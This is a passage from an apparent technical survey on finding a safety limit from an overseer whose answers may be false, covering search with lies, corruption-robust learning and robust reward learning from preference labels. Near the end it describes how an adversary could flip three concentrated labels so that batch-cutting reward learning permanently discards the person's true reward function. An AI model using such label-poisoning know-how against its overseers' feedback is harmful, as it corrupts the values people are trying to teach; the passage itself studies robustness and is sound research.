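### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Probabilistic bisection needs a value for the error rate, p. If the learner assumes too low a value, it gives each answer too much weight and stops too early. For example, a learner might repeat each question until one answer leads by three. If it assumes a 10% error rate, it calculates a 98.6% chance that ten such decisions are all correct, but the chance is actually 86% if the real error rate is 20%.

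Too low an assumption also makes the search slower, because each false answer does more damage than it should. With a true rate of α and an assumed rate of β, the average number of doublings per question is

(1 − α) log 2(1 − β) + α log 2β.

If 20% of answers are false and the learner assumes 20%, the basic number of questions it needs is 36. That number rises to 47 if it assumes 10%, and to 131 if it assumes 5%. If it assumes less than about 3.6%, the true setting tends to lose probability with each question that splits the probability evenly.

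Overestimating the error rate is much less harmful than underestimating it. Assuming 30% when the true rate is 20% raises the basic number of questions only from 36 to 42. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* proves that its noise-tolerant method converges if the assumed rate is above the true one, and describes an update as "overly aggressive" when the assumed rate is too low. If 10% of answers are false, its guarantee is strongest when the learner assumes 25%, and gives 99% confidence after about 115 questions. The guarantee is loose, since the basic number with that assumption is only 23, four more than if the learner knew the true rate.

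## What if nobody knows how many signals are wrong?

Every method so far decides when to stop by using a number that limits the errors, whether a cap k, a fraction r or a probability p. Without such a number, a learner can still find the boundary, but it can't prove that it has unless some signal is guaranteed to be true.

### Why answers alone never settle the matter

Suppose the highest safe setting is 700 and the overseer always tells the truth. The learner asks Q questions, stops and names 700. Now suppose the highest safe setting is 300, but the overseer answers every question as if it were 700. The learner chooses its questions based on the answers it has heard, so it asks the same Q questions, stops at the same point and names 700 again, which is now 400 settings too high. At most Q of the answers were false, but the learner can't rule out that many lies because it has no cap on their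 number.

The argument works for any two settings, so a learner that stops with the right limit when the overseer is truthful will stop with the wrong one for some other overseer. Asking each question a thousand times only raises the number of lies needed to mislead the learner. Choosing the questions at random doesn't help, because an overseer can pretend that the limit is 700 whatever the next question is. A guarantee that the number of lies is finite doesn't help either, since it is finite in this example too.

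The learner can prove a conditional statement, such as "the limit is 700, or the overseer has lied at least 50 times". To prove this, it needs 50 answers of "safe" at 700 and 50 of "unsafe" at 701, because any other limit would contradict at least 50 answers. Somebody still has to judge whether 50 lies are plausible, which amounts to choosing a cap on the number of lies.

A learner that never stops asking can eventually settle on the true limit for good if the total number of lies is finite, but it can't tell when it has done so. Suppose it always favours the setting that the fewest answers contradict, and keeps asking about that setting and the next one up. If the favourite is wrong, a truthful answer to one of these two questions contradicts it. Only lies contradict the true limit, so every wrong favourite is eventually contradicted by more answers than the true limit is.

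### An overseer who never falsely says "that's it"

*Robust and adaptive search* (Disser and Kratsch, 2018) solves the problem for an overseer who can reply "too low", "too high" or "that's it". Any number of the "too low" and "too high" replies may be false, and the learner doesn't know how many, but "that's it" is always true. If the limit is 700, the overseer may call 700 "too low" but won't say "that's it" about any other setting, so the learner can stop as soon as it hears those words.

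Their algorithm is bisection with a recheck at every step. When a reply sends the learner one way, the learner asks again about the last setting where it turned the other way, which is the far end of the range it is about to search. If the reply there is the same as before, the learner goes on. If not, it backs up one step and asks about the far end again, repeating this until a reply confirms the far end or it has backed up all the way to that setting.

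Suppose the limit is 700 and the overseer falsely says "too high" at 512. The learner moves to 256 and gets the answer "too low". It rechecks 512, gets "too low" this time and goes back there. It asks about 512 once more, gets the same answer and moves on to 768. From then on it asks two questions at each step and reaches 700 with its 17th question. With no false answers, the search would have taken 14 questions.

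To count the questions, Disser and Kratsch give every moment of the search a score,

Φ = 2D + 4k,

where D is the number of bisection steps from the current setting to the limit, including any steps back, and k is the number of lies the overseer has yet to tell. Suppose the learner hears a reply, confirms the far end and goes on. If both replies were true, the limit lies between the two settings, so D falls by 1 and Φ by 2. If either reply was a lie, the smaller k takes 4 off the score, and a wrong turn adds at most 2. Either way, two questions have lowered Φ by at least 2.

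The learner uses one question to back up one step. If the reply that caused this was true, the learner is now one step closer to the limit. If it was false, the overseer has one fewer lie left. In both cases, Φ again falls by at least 2.

Each question therefore lowers the score by at least 1 on average. Φ can't be negative, and for n settings it starts at no more than 2 log n + 4k, so the search takes at most 2 log n + 4k questions. In the example, 700 is seven steps from 512, so Φ starts at 14 + 4 = 18. The learner doesn't use k, which appears only in this calculation. It also doesn't need a record of past replies, because its current position determines which setting to recheck.

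Rechecking every step doubles the basic cost from 10 questions to 20, even if the overseer never lies. A second algorithm rechecks less often. At each far end, the learner keeps a tally of how many more replies support its turn than oppose it. It may go c steps beyond the far end for each reply in that margin, and if the margin falls to zero, it jumps straight back. This takes at most (1 + 1/c) log n + (2c + 2)k questions, for any c of at least 1. For 1,024 settings, the bounds are:

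| Lies told | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 33 | 48 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 | 132 |

A learner that doesn't know k still has to choose c, and a large c is a good choice only if the overseer rarely errs. Disser and Kratsch prove that a learner can't avoid this trade-off if it never queries a setting before the one above it in the bisection tree. No such learner can guarantee log n plus a fixed multiple of k. In the proof, the adversary decides whether an answer was true after seeing whether the learner double-checks it. If the learner checks, the adversary makes the answer true, so the check was wasted. If the learner goes on for c steps without checking, the adversary makes the answer false, and the learner has to redo those steps.

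The same bounds hold for permanent faults, with k now counting the settings where the overseer always points the wrong way. Repeating a question at such a setting gets the same wrong reply, so the learner asks about the nearest setting it hasn't tried. None of the settings in between has produced a "that's it", so the limit lies on the same side of all of them. A true reply at the neighbour is therefore as good as a true reply at the original setting. This works only if the limit itself isn't faulty.

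All of this depends on the "that's it" signal being trustworthy. That assumption suits Disser and Kratsch's example of searching for one file in a large, slightly disordered register, because the searcher recognizes the right file on sight. It suits a safety boundary less well. Confirming that 700 is exactly the limit takes two trusted tests, at 700 and 701, and anyone with access to such tests could ignore the overseer and find the limit by bisection with ten of them.

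Without a cap on the number of wrong signals, the learner must also know that a limit exists. If no setting is safe, it will never receive the answer "that's it", and it can't distinguish this from a long series of lies. With a cap of k wrong signals, it can stop after 2 log n + 4k questions and conclude that no limit exists.

### When the cap is too generous

People who can't say how many answers are false may still be willing to name a maximum they are sure of. The standard strategies for a fixed budget then allow for that many lies, however few the overseer tells. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) describes a search in which the number of questions depends mostly on how many lies are actually told.

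To spot a false answer, the learner looks for the run of identical answers that follows it, which plain bisection ignores. The learner suspects an answer if about the next log d answers all point the other way, where d is the position of the suspected question in the search. To make such runs unlikely by chance, the learner shifts the whole scale by a random amount before starting. True answers after the first then behave like coin tosses, so a run of r identical answers has probability 2^(−r). The required run gets longer as the search goes on, which keeps false alarms rare.

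When an answer looks suspicious, the learner asks that question once more. If the new answer later looks suspicious too, it asks again. An answer that the overseer has given k + 1 times must be true, and the learner never questions it again. A simpler version of the method asks each suspected question 2k + 1 times, so each suspicious answer leads to more repeat questions when the cap k is higher.

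Each lie wastes about log log N questions, asked between the lie and its discovery. On average, the whole search takes about log N + K log log N questions, plus smaller terms, where K is the expected number of lies the overseer tells. One of the smaller terms is proportional to the cap k, because the learner has to confirm its final setting. It keeps asking whether the limit is 700, using two comparisons each time, until it has either k + 1 "yes" replies or more "no" replies than "yes" replies.

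A higher cap on lies raises the minimum number of questions for any method that relies on comparisons. With a cap of k, the learner needs at least k + 1 answers at 700 and another k + 1 at 701 to reject both neighbours of 700. With a cap of 20, even a truthful overseer must answer at least 42 questions, compared with 10 if the learner knew that every answer was true. Each lie the cap allows unnecessarily adds two questions to this minimum.

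Dagan and colleagues use the search for sorting, where each new item needs its own search and one cap limits the total number of lies across all searches. Most searches then contain far fewer lies than the cap allows, and the learner can't know in advance which ones. The method still fails if the overseer exceeds the cap, so it helps only people who can safely overestimate the number of lies.

### Counting mistakes instead of proving the answer

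A machine already in use may not need a final answer, and its operators may be satisfied if it rarely chooses a bad setting for a job. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study this goal for limits that change from job to job. In each of T rounds, the learner sees d features of the job, such as the load and the temperature. The limit for that job is a weighted sum of the features, with the same unknown weights in every round. The learner proposes a setting, and the overseer says whether the limit is above or below it. In C of the rounds the overseer may answer falsely, and the learner doesn't know C.

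A proposal has a loss of 1 if it misses the true limit by more than a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a learner that knew the weights from the start. The second learner would have zero loss, so regret here is the number of proposals with a loss of 1. The learner never observes its losses. It receives "above" or "below", which doesn't show how far off the proposal was.

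If C were known, conservative cuts would be enough, though they are hard to find in several dimensions. With three or more weights, the learner's past questions may not provide a safe cut, however many it has asked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that, with d weights, after 2dC(d + 1) + 1 informative questions there is some other plane that separates a point near the centre of the hypothesis set from all the weights that at most C answers contradict, and so provides a safe cut. With four weights and one false answer, that means 41 questions for each cut.

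When the cap on false answers is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies of the search, each built to tolerate a number of false answers proportional to log T, and uses copy j with probability 2^(−j). If 100 answers are false, copy 7 receives fewer than one of them on average, because the learner uses it in only one round out of 128. The common method of starting with a small guess for the cap and doubling it whenever the losses show that it was too low doesn't work here, because the learner can't see its losses or tell which answers are false.

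Copies 1 to 6 make about 98% of the proposals in this example and may have discarded the true weights. To correct them, the learner also applies each copy's cuts to every lower-numbered copy. Cuts from copy 7 therefore remove the wrong weights that copies 1 to 6 have settled on. The method requires that the adversary not know which copy the learner will use next. Regret is at most about d³(C + log T), times further logarithmic factors, so each false answer may cause many bad proposals.

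*Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) reduces this to O(C + d log(1/ε)), which is optimal up to a constant factor. The C term is unavoidable because an adversary who falsifies the first C answers can stop the learner from learning anything in those rounds.

Their learner spreads a density over all the weights and never discards any. It proposes a setting with equal mass on either side, not counting a window of width ε around the proposal. It then multiplies the density by 3/2 on the side the overseer favours and by 1/2 on the other side, and leaves the window unchanged. Probabilistic bisection uses the same multipliers when it assumes a 25% error rate, but the proof here doesn't require the errors to be random.

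The proof follows the mass close to the true weights. A false answer reduces it by at most half. A true answer after a bad proposal multiplies it by 3/2, because all of this mass is then on the favoured side. The window ensures that a true answer after a good proposal never reduces it. The mass can't exceed 1, so the number of bad proposals is limited.

On a continuous dial 1,024 notches long, with a tolerance of one notch, about 1/1,024 of the mass starts close to the limit. If L is the number of bad proposals in truthful rounds and C is the number of false answers, then (3/2)^L is at most 1,024 × 2^C, so L is at most about 1.71(10 + C). With ten false answers, the learner makes at most 34 bad proposals in truthful rounds and ten more in the false ones, however many rounds it runs.

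This bound of C + log N seems lower than the minimum of log N + k log log N for a fixed number k of lies. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that the older result assumes a fixed k and a very large N, and that it counts every question. Regret counts only the bad proposals, so questions close to the limit add nothing to it.

Over 10,000 rounds, 44 bad proposals are 0.44% of the total, but the bound doesn't restrict which rounds they fall in. An adversary can save the false answers for the jobs where a mistake does the most harm. The learner can't certify any single proposal as good, and it can't calculate the bound, because the bound depends on the unknown C. The bound also doesn't limit how far off a proposal can be, since a proposal 500 notches off counts the same as one two notches off.

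A second algorithm by Paes Leme and colleagues takes the size of the overseer's errors into account. Its loss is the distance from the limit, and it measures corruption as the total distance between the overseer's judgements and the truth over all rounds. An overseer whose gauge is off by 1/T in every round would have a C of T by the simple count, but 1 by this measure. The algorithm also runs in polynomial time, whereas the running time of the density method grows as T^d. Both algorithms assume that the limit is a weighted sum of the features. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) extends the approach to limits that vary with the features in other ways, provided they don't change too abruptly.

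### The price of not knowing

Research on pricing has since measured how much a learner loses by not knowing C. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers a seller whose buyers all value a product at the same unknown amount. A price just below that value costs the seller almost nothing, while a price just above it loses the whole sale. The seller sees only whether each buyer bought, and C of these signals may be false.

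Their learner bisects the range of prices, rechecks both ends of the current range before each step and backs up if a reply contradicts it. Once the range is no wider than 1/T of the original, the learner settles on its lower end. If it knows C, it tests both ends until they have passed C + 1 times. Each pass in a wrong range requires at least one false signal, so C + 1 passes prove the range is right. The learner's regret is O(C + log T).

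Without a value for C, the learner can never stop testing. If the range is too high, the lower end produces no sales, which reveals the mistake. If the range is too low, the lower end sells well, and only a test of the upper end can reveal the mistake. But when the range is right, each such test loses a sale, so the learner tests the upper end less and less often. On its s-th visit to the range, it tests with probability 4 ln(T/δ)/s, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a million rounds and a δ of 1%, it tests on each of the first 73 visits and on about one in a hundred by visit 7,400.

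That adds up to roughly 700 tests over the million rounds if the learner stays in the right range, whereas a learner that knew C was 10 could stop after 11 passes. If a wrong range survives many tests, the adversary must have used many false signals on it, so the resulting loss is proportional to C. The total regret is O(C + log² T) with high probability.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) extends both results to values that depend on d features. It also proves that the step from log T to log² T is unavoidable. No learner that doesn't know C can guarantee, with probability 1 − 1/T, regret of at most a multiple of C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T.

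The proof compares two histories that look identical, as in the example of 300 and 700. In the first, buyers value the product at €50 and every signal is true. Each price above €50 loses a sale, so a learner with low regret can rarely try one. If we divide the rounds into stretches, each several times as long as all the earlier ones combined, at least one stretch must contain very few rounds with a price above €50.

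In the other history, buyers value the product at €100. The adversary falsifies all s rounds before that stretch and another s rounds chosen at random within it. With probability at least about 1/(2√T), the randomly chosen rounds include every trial of a price above €50. The learner then receives the same signals as if the value were €50, and it keeps charging €50 or less for nearly the whole stretch. The stretch is long enough for the lost revenue to exceed the guarantee, and 1/(2√T) is far more than the permitted failure rate of 1/T. The argument fails if the learner knows C, because it can then set different prices in the two histories even though the signals are the same.

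## Is a false "safe" as costly as a false "unsafe"?

If the highest safe setting is 700, a false "unsafe" at 512 may leave the machine running too slowly, while a false "safe" at 900 may get somebody hurt. The search strategies that assume a cap on the number of lies treat these two errors as equal. But some overseers err in only one direction, which shortens the search. Because a false "safe" does more harm, a learner that has to stop early should report a setting below its best guess, and it may have to avoid some tests.

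### When only "unsafe" can be false

Mathematicians call one-sided errors *half-lies*. Pelc gives an example from optical communication, where a detector can miss a photon but can't register one that nobody sent. A nervous supervisor errs in the same way if they stop some harmless runs but never pass a dangerous one, so every "safe" is true but an "unsafe" may be false.

Suppose a dial has three settings, 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is certainly safe, and the learner wants to find the limit, the highest safe setting. The overseer may tell one half-lie, which here means a false "unsafe". The learner first asks about 2. If the overseer says "safe", the limit is 2, because a "safe" is always true. If the overseer says "unsafe", the learner asks about 1. A "safe" then means the limit is 1 or 2, and asking about 2 again determines which, because the overseer can't give a second false "unsafe". An "unsafe"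 rules out 2 as the limit, since both answers would then be lies, and asking about 1 again determines whether the limit is 0 or 1. Three questions are always enough, but the learner would need five if the lie could go in either direction.

The saving is usually smaller than that. Dumitriu and Spencer proved that, for a fixed number of half-lies k and a long search, a learner with Q questions can search about 2^k × 2^Q/C(Q, k) settings. That is 2^k times as many as when either answer can be a lie, so the learner saves about k questions. This is because a half-lie can only replace a true "safe", and in a long search nearly all sequences of true answers contain about as many "safe" as "unsafe" answers. Each lie therefore has about Q/2 possible places instead of Q.

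For one half-lie and 1,024 settings, the minimum is 13 questions instead of 14. Pelc reports that it must be one or two below the two-sided counting bound of 14, and 12 questions are too few. A setting whose true answers include j "safe" answers uses up j + 1 answer sequences, one without a lie and j with one. Even if the settings' true answers were the 1,024 sequences with the fewest "safe" answers, the settings would need 4,958 sequences in total, and 12 answers can form only 4,096.

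Rivest and colleagues show that restricting lies to one direction, called half-lies, doesn't change the main terms in the number of comparisons needed, log N + k log log N. It does make the search simpler, because the settings not yet ruled out always form a single block. The learner therefore needs 13 or 14 comparisons with one half-lie, compared with 14 or 15 with one lie in either direction.

Rivest and colleagues also prove that this search is equivalent to a problem without lies. Suppose a machine has four speed limits, for heat, vibration, noise and braking distance, and the overseer can check only one of them at a time. A failed check proves that the speed is too high. A passed check is like a "safe" that may be false, because the speed may still exceed one of the other limits. Finding the lowest of the four limits takes as many questions as a search with three half-lies. For 1,024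 settings, that is at most 21 questions, compared with 40 for bisecting each limit separately.

### When most of the answers are false

Knowing that lies go in only one direction helps much more when the number of lies grows with the number of questions. Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues (2020), in *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel*, prove that a learner who may ask any yes-no question can tolerate any fraction of these half-lies below 100%. If lies can go in both directions, the fraction must be below one third. At the long-run rate their strategy achieves, searching 1,024 settings takes about 35 questions if 30% of the answers are false and about 82 if half are. With two-sided lies, it takes 144 questions when 30% of the answers are false.

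Their learner can count the lies as they happen. For example, it can divide the settings into six groups and give each group a different four-digit code with exactly two 1s. It asks, one digit at a time, whether the right group's code has a 1 in that position. A half-lie can turn a true "yes" into a "no", but not the reverse. If the learner hears "yes" twice, there was no lie. If it hears "yes" once, there was exactly one lie, and only three groups have a 1 in that position. If it never hears "yes", it has learned nothing about the group, but the overseer has used up two lies.

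To finish the search, Deppe and colleagues use a slower procedure that also works with comparisons on a dial. The learner starts at the lowest setting and keeps asking about the next higher one until the overseer says "safe", then moves up to it and repeats the process. Every "safe" is true, so false answers can delay the learner but never lead it to an unsafe setting. If at most half of the answers are false, 2,046 questions are enough for 1,024 settings.

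This tolerance depends on choosing questions in light of earlier answers. If all the questions are asked in a single batch, their number can't stay proportional to log N once a quarter of the answers may be false, the same threshold as for two-sided lies. When the number of half-lies is fixed, however, *Non-adaptive and two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (2022) notes that two batches do as well asymptotically as choosing each question after seeing the previous answer.

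If every "unsafe" is true and only "safe" can be false, the learner needs exactly the same number of questions as in the reverse case. But the slow procedure then has to start at the top of the dial and work down, so the learner tests every dangerous setting.

### Lies with different prices

Some lies may be harder to tell than others. An attacker might need only one complaint to stop a harmless run but have to bribe several people to get a dangerous one approved. *Searching with lies under error cost constraints* (Ahlswede, Cicalese and Deppe) gives each kind of lie a cost and caps the total at e. Its upper and lower bounds match only when e is a multiple of w, the lowest cost of any lie. *Two Batch Search with Lie Cost* (Ahlswede, Cicalese and colleagues) closes the gap with a strategy that needs only two batches of questions.

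The attacker can tell at most m lies, where m is e/w rounded down. Let F be the number of different sequences of m lies that fit the attacker's budget. In a long search, the learner can handle about 2^m/F times as many settings as it could against m lies of any kind.

Suppose the attacker has a budget of 5, a false "unsafe" uses 2 and a false "safe" uses 3. The attacker can tell two lies, and at most one can be a false "safe". That allows three of the four possible sequences, so the learner can handle 4/3 as many settings as against two unrestricted lies. If a false "safe" uses 5 instead, the only pair within the budget is two false "unsafe" answers. The learner can then handle four times as many settings as against two unrestricted lies, as if a false "safe" were impossible. The attacker can still use the whole budget on one false "safe", which is the lie that could cause an accident, but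 allowing for it adds almost nothing to the number of questions.

### The most cautious surviving boundary

A learner that runs out of questions can still choose the lowest boundary left in its hypothesis set, which is safe under every allowed pattern of lies. If the overseer lies at most k times, a setting is certainly safe once the overseer has said "safe" k + 1 times at that setting or above, because all of those answers would be lies if the boundary were lower.

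The table applies this to the 14-question search for 700, in which the overseer's first answer was false and the learner allowed for one lie. It leaves out questions that didn't change the result.

| Question | Setting tested | Answer | Highest setting certain to be safe | Usable settings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | unsafe (false) | 0 | 700 |
| 3 | 405 | safe | 277 | 423 |
| 4 | 478 | safe | 405 | 295 |
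| 5 | 578 | safe | 478 | 222 |
| 7 | 664 | safe | 664 | 36 |
| 9 | 694 | safe | 694 | 6 |
| 14 | 700 | safe | 700 | 0 |

A cautious learner that stops after five questions gives up almost a third of the usable range. The loss falls sharply at the seventh question because the overseer has no lies left by then, so its "safe" answer at 664 must be true.

If a learner knew that only "unsafe" answers could be false, it would not have to wait for a second "safe". The same answers would let it run the machine at 277 after two questions and at 578 after five. Knowing this saves only one question in the complete search, but it makes a large difference if the search stops early.

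If the overseer breaks the cap by falsely saying "safe" twice at 900, however, the learner will treat 900 as certain.

### Errors of limited size

Some overseers are always slightly wrong rather than occasionally very wrong. If every judgement is off by at most five settings, a "safe" at 512 proves that the limit is at least 507. The learner can subtract five from its highest "safe", however many judgements are wrong. If up to k answers may also be off by any amount, it can subtract five from the (k + 1)th highest "safe" instead. In the search above, that gives 473 after five questions.

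*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) derives a similar margin for overseers who score an AI agent's proposed actions. Each action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a harmless fallback action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. Suppose no action is more useful than the fallback by more than B, and accurate scores would give every harmful action a penalty of at least κ. Then λ = B/κ is enough to rule out harmful actions.

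If the overseers' scoring errors add up to at most σ, a penalty can shrink by at most 2σ, because the scores of both the action and the fallback may be wrong. A λ of B/(κ − 2σ) is then enough. With B = 1 and κ = 2, this threshold is 0.5 without errors, 1 when σ is 0.5, and 5 when σ is 0.9, and the guarantee no longer holds when σ reaches 1.

### When the test itself does harm

A learner that finds the limit by running the machine may cause damage every time it tries an unsafe speed. *Two eggs any style* (2022) describes a well-known puzzle about this, without lies, in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using a limited supply of eggs. With one egg, the only sure method is to go up floor by floor, but more eggs allow larger steps.

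Very little theory combines harmful tests with false answers. The closest result is a formula by Sereno, which Pelc reports. It covers a search on a continuous line with at most e lies and at most B "unsafe" answers. To narrow the limit down to a fraction ε of the line, the learner needs the smallest Q for which

ε ≥ [C(Q, 0) + … + C(Q, e)]/[C(Q, 0) + … + C(Q, B)].

For ε = 1/1,024, the formula gives these numbers of questions:

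| "Unsafe" answers allowed | All answers true | One answer may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | impossible |
| 2 | 45 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 19 | 79 |
| 4 | 13 | 30 |
| 5 | 11 | 20 |

If one answer may be a lie, an ordinary search needs only four more questions, but a search that allows three "unsafe" answers needs 60 more. The learner can't trust a single "unsafe" answer, and confirming it uses up another of the three.

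The formula is an imperfect fit for a real machine because it assumes that the learner may ask any yes-no question, not just test one speed. It also limits the number of "unsafe" answers rather than the number of unsafe tests. It therefore ignores the damage when the overseer falsely says "safe" while the machine is damaging itself, but counts a false "unsafe" at a harmless speed in full.

*Binary Search with Distance-Dependent Costs* (Leng, 2023) models the harm more realistically but leaves out false answers. The penalty for each test grows with its distance from the limit, and it can follow a different formula above the limit than below it. The learner finds out its total penalty only at the end.

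Research on pricing covers both false signals and a penalty for overshooting, since a price above the buyer's value loses the sale. Castiglioni and Stradi note that without false signals, the lowest possible regret over T rounds grows only as log log T. Bisection overshoots too often to achieve this, so the learner instead raises the price in small steps. If the buyer's value lies in a range of width Δ, as a fraction of the highest price, each step is Δ². There are at most 1/Δ steps and each sale on the way loses at most Δ, so the climb costs about as much as one lost sale, and the overshoot that ends it costs one more. Each climb squares the width of the range, which shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Getting that far takes at most five overshoots, compared with up to 16 for bisection.

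Kalupahana and colleagues' regret bound still allows the learner to overshoot many times when some signals are false. A shop can accept that because each overshoot loses at most one sale, but the harm from an unsafe test may have no such limit. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* also gives the example of a doctor who learns only whether each dose was too high or too low. The loss in that example is the distance from the right dose, so an overdose counts the same as an equally large underdose.

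## How do learners with many parameters cope with false feedback?

A learner can count the contradictions against each of the dial's 1,024 settings. But a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour may have more than 131,000 adjustable weights, with too many combinations for any learner to list. Safe cuts are hard to find even in contextual search, where the limit depends on a handful of weights. A learner with a large model therefore works with a small sample of candidates, and its protection against false feedback depends on how it decides which to keep.

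### Counting votes in a batch

Xie and colleagues designed Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting after Safe MPC Alignment, their earlier method, in which one false correction can permanently remove the right answer. The newer method learns a reward function from preference labels by repeating three steps.

First, the learner adjusts 16 reward networks in parallel to fit the past feedback. It discards any that fail the voting test in the third step and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others.

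Second, the robot plans motions using the average score of the 16 models, and the learner searches for pairs of motion clips that the models rank differently. If *a* models prefer one clip and *b* prefer the other, the pair's disagreement score is 4*ab*/16². An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The overseer sees only pairs that score above 0.75, so at least five models must disagree with the rest. The learner collects ten labels this way.

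Third, each model gets one vote for each label it agrees with. The designer chooses γ, the largest share of labels in a batch that may be false. The learner keeps a model only if it agrees with at least a share 1 − γ of the labels in every batch. If γ is 20%, a model needs at least eight votes in each batch of ten labels.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the rule with a batch of three labels, of which the third is false. The person's true reward function agrees only with the first two, so it gets two votes. A learner that requires all three votes discards it. With γ set to one third, two votes are enough, so the learner keeps the true function. It also keeps some wrong models, such as those that agree with the false label and only one of the true ones. The learner doesn't need to identify the false label, but it needs later batches to remove these wrong models.

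### Results with flipped labels

In the experiments, a computer program acted as the overseer. It ranked each pair by the true reward function and then flipped a random selection of labels in each batch. The comparison method fitted three reward models to all the labels at once, using the standard choice model with no special protection against false labels. The table gives average scores over five runs on three tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged figure, and standing up with a humanoid.

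| Task | Method | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Standard | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Cartpole | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker | Standard | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| Walker | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid | Standard | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Humanoid | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

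With 30% of labels false, the standard method lost 70% of its score on Cartpole and 38% on Walker, while batch cutting lost 19% and 9%. Batch cutting's advantage was smaller for a four-legged robot learning to stand on its hind legs. With 20% of labels false, the standard method's score fell by 39 points and batch cutting's by 32, though batch cutting still scored higher.

Learning from partly false feedback also took more labels. When 20% of the labels were false, Xie and colleagues used 800 instead of 500 for Cartpole, 1,200 instead of 800 for Walker, and 1,500 instead of 1,000 for Humanoid.

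In all these runs, γ matched the actual rate of false labels, which a designer wouldn't normally know. Xie and colleagues also tried other values of γ on Walker while keeping 20% of the labels false. Performance dropped sharply when γ was zero, but setting it to 30% made little difference. They expect a higher γ to require more labels in general, because each batch then removes fewer models. As with the assumed error rate in probabilistic bisection, a moderate overestimate seems much safer than an underestimate.

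### A cap on every batch

Xie and colleagues prove that the learner never discards the person's reward function if no batch contains more false labels than γ allows. This condition is stricter than a cap on the overall rate of false labels. Their program flipped labels batch by batch at the rate corresponding to γ, so the condition apparently held throughout the experiments.

The assumption that the share of false labels in each batch stays within a cap γ would fail quickly if the overseer makes independent mistakes. If each label has a 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten contains three or more false labels 32% of the time. Over 120 batches, at least one is practically certain to exceed a γ of 20%. Even with γ at 50%, the chance that some batch exceeds the cap is about 54%. Larger batches help because the share of false labels varies less. Splitting the same 1,200 labels into 12 batches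 of 100 lowers the chance to about 7%, even with γ at 30%.

An adversary can create a bad batch deliberately. If γ is 20% and batches contain ten labels, flipping three of 1,200 labels (0.25%) permanently rules out the person's reward function, provided all three are in the same batch. The flips also rule out every other model that ranks that batch's ten pairs as the person would, so the learner can't fall back on a close substitute.

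A learner that added up contradictions over all batches, as Berlekamp's search does over all questions, would withstand this attack. But to allow for 240 false labels in 1,200, it would have to count more than 240 contradictions of a model before discarding it. Counting within each batch lets the learner discard models sooner but makes it vulnerable to concentrated false labels.

The published bound on the number of labels has a different gap, because Xie and colleagues prove it only for true feedback. In that case, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the accuracy required, as in bisection. The proof relies on every surviving model agreeing with every label in the last batch, which limits how often a survivor can be wrong about new pairs. This step fails once a model can contradict two labels and still survive.

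Allowing for false answers can slow learning even when the overseer makes no mistakes. A batch of ten evenly spaced comparisons divides the speed dial into eleven blocks. If all the answers are true, a learner that trusts every answer keeps only one block. A learner that allows for two false answers keeps the true block and up to two on either side, or as many as five of the eleven.

### Ignoring corrections that don't make sense

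Another way to deal with bad feedback is to discount corrections that the learner's model can't explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this approach for a different problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot's model may leave out something the person cares about, and then none of its hypotheses is right.

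Their robot uses each correction or demonstration to estimate the weights θ that describe what the person wants and a confidence β. β is the reliability parameter from Jeon and colleagues' model, but the robot estimates it instead of treating it as fixed. If some θ explains the input well, the robot becomes confident in that θ. If none does, the most likely β is low for every θ. In the extreme case where β is zero, the input is equally likely under every θ, so the robot's beliefs about θ don't change.

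In one example, a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its model includes efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table produced the right weights and a high β. A real person's slightly clumsy demonstration produced the right weights with less confidence. When the demonstration instead kept the cup away from a person's body, which the model didn't include, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

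Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to a low β, including stopping to ask for clarification and dismissing the correction and carrying on. For a safety boundary, dismissal is risky because the correction may concern a hazard that the model doesn't represent. In the cup example, the robot would ignore the person's attempt to keep the cup at a distance.

This filter is also poorly suited to catching lies. If a person presses "up" instead of "down", some set of weights explains the correction perfectly, and an adversary can choose false corrections that fit equally well. More flexible models make this easier because they can explain more kinds of feedback. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing feature for slight human noise, especially when the hypothesis space is large. In that case, they say, only much more feedback can reveal that no hypothesis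 explains all of it.

### When a false explanation costs more than a false answer

An overseer who explains a correction gives the learner more information. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) analyses a learner that justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. The learner might label a photo "zebra" because the photo resembles an earlier one of a zebra. If the animal is a horse, the overseer gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two photos, such as the missing stripes. A robot's overseer might similarly explain that a run was unsafe because the floor was wet, unlike in an earlier, safe run.

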